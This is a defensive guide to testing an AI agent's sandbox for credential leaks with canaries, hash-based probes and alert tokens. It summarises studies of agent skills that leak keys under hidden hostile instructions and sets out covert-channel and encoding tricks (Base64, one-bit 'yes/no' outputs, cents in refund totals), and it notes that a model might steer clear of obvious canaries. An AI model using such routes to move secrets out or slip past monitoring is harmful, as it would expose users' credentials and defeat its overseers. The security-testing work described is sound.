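The developer first lists every secret the host can read and every place that holds a copy. A database password may be in an environment variable, in the host's memory and in an old log. Other customers' data belongs on the list too, even though it isn't a credential.

The next step is to build a test copy of the server and put a different canary in each place. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether language models reveal private examples in their prompts, includes a canary of 64 hexadecimal digits made from random bytes. That gives 256 random bits, so nobody will guess the value and it won't appear by chance. If the software checks a secret's format, the canary also needs the right prefix and length.

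Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) recommends using a different canary token in each location. A token reused across locations would show that something leaked but not where from. The developer keeps the list of token values and their locations away from the worker.

### Running the jobs and tracing each hit

The developer then runs probes that search for the canaries, as well as ordinary tasks, which can reveal leaks that nobody thought to look for.

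Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, used this method to test 3,156 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They ran the skills in containers with marked fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and program arguments, and recorded network traffic, file changes and printed output. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material it read.

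Running both ordinary tasks and attacks mattered because 237 of the 520 skills that the team finally confirmed as leaking or malicious stayed below its threshold for leaks on ordinary tasks but revealed a credential under attack.

Printed output exposed credentials in 394 of the 520 skills (75.8%), usually because a developer had left in a debugging line. Only 68 skills (13.1%) sent credentials to an attacker. Many of these skills need credentials to work, so the percentages don't predict how often an empty worker would leak, but they do suggest searching printed output before setting up elaborate network tests.

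Someone then has to trace every hit. The sandbox tests flagged 1,427 skills, but reviewers found that 907 of them sent a credential as documented, for a purpose that required it. For the refund agent, the developer looks up which canary appeared, then uses the run number and the host's log to find the code that moved it. After fixing the code, the developer repeats the failed test and then the full set, because a fix can move a leak to another exit.

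### Eight places and six exits

The refund agent's test has canaries in eight places, and the developer searches six exits for them:

- the value the program returns when it ends
- its printed output
- errors, including those a tool handler sends into the worker
- the arguments it passes to tools
- network traffic, including name lookups
- the logs that the host and its platform keep

The table shows a test in progress. "Clear" means the canary didn't appear and the positive control worked. A blank cell means the test hasn't been run yet.

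| Canary planted in | Return value | Printed output | Errors | Tool arguments | Network | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host variables: database password | Clear | Clear | **Found** | | Clear | **Found** |
| Process environment: token of the launcher that starts the worker | Clear | Clear | Clear | | Clear | |
| Configuration file: backup storage key | Clear | Clear | Clear | | Clear | |
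| Database row: private note on one of the job's orders | Clear | Clear | | | | Clear |
| Host memory: session token the host obtained after starting | | | Clear | | Clear | |
| Metadata service: temporary cloud credential | | Clear | | | Clear | |
| Previous run: reference number in an earlier job's orders | | **Found** | | Clear | | |
| Another tenant: order from a different shop | Clear | Clear | Clear | | | |

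Successful lookups keep the database password hidden, but a failed one might expose it. To test this, the developer stops the test database halfway through a run. The database library then raises an error containing the full connection address, including the canary password. If someone had changed the bridge during debugging to return the full error text instead of a fixed sentence, the canary would enter the worker, where a hostile program could print it.

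Restoring the fixed sentence clears the "Errors" cell but not the "Logs" cell, because the host still writes the full error to its own log. To clear the "Logs" cell, the host must remove the password from the error before logging it.

Suppose the developer also began reusing workers to save start-up time, which is a common design. AWS Lambda reuses its execution environments, and AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* explains that temporary files remain as long as the environment exists. AWS tells developers not to keep user data there, to avoid leaks between runs.

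In the refund test, the first job saves its rows to a scratch file. A probe in the second job lists the scratch directory and prints what it finds, including the first job's canary. Deleting that file would fix this case but would not clear anything left in memory, as n8n's users discovered. The developer goes back to destroying the worker after each job and repeats both halves of the test.

Three of the other rows need special preparation:

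- **Host memory.** If the worker is a Node.js thread, the developer should have a handler return a small buffer while the canary is in another one. Node.js may send the whole shared pool with any message, not just with a thread's start-up data.
- **Metadata service.** A stand-in service on the test network supplies the canary and records every request. If a request arrives, the worker can reach the service even if it never prints the credential.
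- **Another tenant.** Two made-up shops should run jobs at the same time. A microVM can't help if the agent's server connects a user to the wrong session, and AWS lists matching sessions to users among its customers' responsibilities. Rabin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of OpenAI's sandbox, in which files uploaded in one session were accessible from another.

### What a text search misses

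Searching for the exact canary, like scanning outgoing messages, catches accidental leaks but misses values that hostile code has disguised. The threat model in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) includes attackers who ask an agent for credentials in an encoding such as Base64 or hexadecimal, or who spread the leak over several replies.

Services that remove secrets from logs can miss some of them. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software projects, hides secrets in its logs. An older version of its documentation says that GitHub searches for exact matches and common encodings such as Base64. But GitHub's *Secrets* warns that this isn't guaranteed to work, because a value can be transformed in many ways. Redaction can also hide a leak from the tester, who should search the output before it is redacted.

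A better search covers common encodings and fragments of the canary. Any 16 consecutive digits are enough to identify it, and a 64-digit canary has 49 such fragments. A canary's Base64 encoding depends on where the canary starts within the surrounding data, so each canary has three possible forms.

Even this search fails if the program encrypts the canary or releases it a little at a time. A program that prints "yes" or "no" can reveal one bit per run, so 256 runs are enough to copy a 256-bit key. The refund total can carry more, because the cents can take any of 100 values if nobody checks them. That is about 6.6 bits per total, so 39 totals could carry the whole key without any one of them looking suspicious.

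Searching the exits therefore can't prove that hostile code has no way to send a secret. The test for readable secrets matters more against such code, because a program can't encode a value it has never read. Searching the exits is still necessary to catch secrets that the host itself sends to the wrong place.

### Giving the probe only a hash

A probe that searches for a canary needs a way to recognise it. If the developer puts the canary's value in the probe's code, the worker then contains the canary, and the probe may find its own copy. The developer can instead give the probe a hash of the canary. The probe can then hash each value it finds and check for a match, but nobody can recover the canary's 256 random bits from the hash.

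This Python function checks a block of data against a set of hashes:

```
import hashlib

def find_canaries(data, labels):
    found = set()
    for i in range(len(data) - 63):
        digest = hashlib.sha256(data[i:i + 64]).hexdigest()
        if digest in labels:
            found.add(labels[digest])
    return found
```

Here `data` holds the raw bytes of a file or an environment variable, and `labels` maps each hash to a short name such as `c3`. The function hashes every run of 64 bytes because the canaries are 64 characters long. If the probe finds the backup storage key's canary, it reports `c3` and the name of the file. The host looks up `c3` in its own list, and the canary never leaves the worker.

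This gives the developer evidence that the worker can read a secret, even when every output channel is blocked or redacted. It also keeps the canary out of test reports and the model's context. The report `c3` contains information about the secret, but no text search would recognise it. A hostile program exploits the same weakness when it outputs "yes" or "no".

The method should be used only with random canaries, because someone who obtained the hash of a short real password could guess likely passwords until one matched.

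A hash check can also miss a secret in several ways:

- The worker contains the canary in an encoded or split form, so no run of 64 bytes matches. The developer can add hashes of common encodings, using the right length for each.
- The probe doesn't look in the right place, such as a memory region or a mounted directory it doesn't know about.
- The secret enters the worker only under certain conditions, such as the error when the database is down.
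- The program can use the secret through a tool without reading it.
- The host sends the secret elsewhere without passing it through the worker.

The first three need more probes. The last two need the tests for use and for sending.

### Alerts when someone uses a canary

Some canaries partly work like real keys and raise an alert when anyone tries to use them. They can catch leaks that a text search misses, such as an encoded key, because a thief has to decode the key before using it.

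Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected an intruder this way in April 2025. The attacker took secrets through a flawed automated workflow, then used a program called TruffleHog to check which keys worked. One key was an AWS canary, and checking it triggered an alert. TruffleHog can recognise some free canary tokens without contacting AWS, so a poorly chosen canary might not have triggered an alert. A capable model searching for secrets might also avoid an obvious fake, so the canary's name and format should match those of the real secrets around it.

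AWS keys from the security company Thinkst are useless to a thief because they have no permissions and no connection to the defender's own systems (*A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens*, 2022). Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* says that an alert may take 2 to 30 minutes, so a tester shouldn't record a run as clear as soon as it ends. The developer should also use each key once deliberately to confirm that the alert arrives.

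The alert goes off only if someone tries the key, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that the key stayed out of reach. A thief may store the key for months or decide not to test it.

### Keeping the test itself safe

Testing for leaks can easily expose a real secret. If a probe finds a live payments key and prints it, the key goes to the model's vendor and into several logs, and someone has to revoke it. The test copy of the server should hold canaries in place of all live credentials. It also needs its own database, with a canary as the actual password, so that connections and errors behave as they do in production.

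The test software mustn't put the canaries in the worker either. This can happen if someone passes their list as a command-line argument, mounts the whole test directory or leaves the list in an environment variable. The worker should receive only the probe and the hashes, and it should start through the production launcher. A result file should record the canary's label and where the probe found it, but not its value. Kenney and colleagues similarly reported only counts and yes-or-no results.

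The positive control is an exception, because the developer gives a worker a canary on purpose. It should run in a separate worker with its own canary, and the developer should destroy both afterwards. Otherwise a leftover copy of the canary could look like a real leak in the next test.

### When to test again

A clean result applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. The table lists the changes most likely to affect it.

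| Change | What it can expose | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Another credential, new error messages or a new way to send data | All eight rows for that tool's arguments, results and errors |
| Runtime upgrade | Different defaults for inheritance, memory or networking | The whole table |
| Changed mount | Files from the host or from earlier jobs | Every probe that reads files, and the previous-run row |
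| Changed environment variable | A new secret, or a setting that weakens the sandbox | The host-variable and process-environment rows, plus anything the setting controls |

Each new secret on the host needs its own canary and row. The developer can run the quick probes automatically before each release and the slower tests, such as those with two tenants, only when a change affects them.

Managed services also need regular tests, because the provider can change them without the customer doing anything. AWS's change to AgentCore's name lookups improved security, but another update could open a route that used to be closed. Weekly tests would catch this even if the developer had released nothing.

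### Pass criteria

A reviewer should be able to check each of these points from the test record, without relying on the developer's description of the sandbox:

- The inventory lists every secret and every known copy, and each place has its own canary.
- A positive control shows that each probe and each search can find a canary.
- No probe can read a canary in the worker. This includes tests with failed tool calls, consecutive jobs and simultaneous jobs for different tenants.
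- Each credential works only for the actions on a written list, and the target service's log shows no effect from any other request.
- No canary appears at any exit, either as plain text, in a common encoding or as a 16-digit fragment, and no alert arrives within 30 minutes.
- Every one of the 48 cells has a result, or a written reason why it can't apply. An untested or unknown cell fails.
- The record gives the number of runs for any test whose behaviour varies, since five clean runs rule out very little.
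- The tools, runtime version, mounts and environment variables in the record match those in production.
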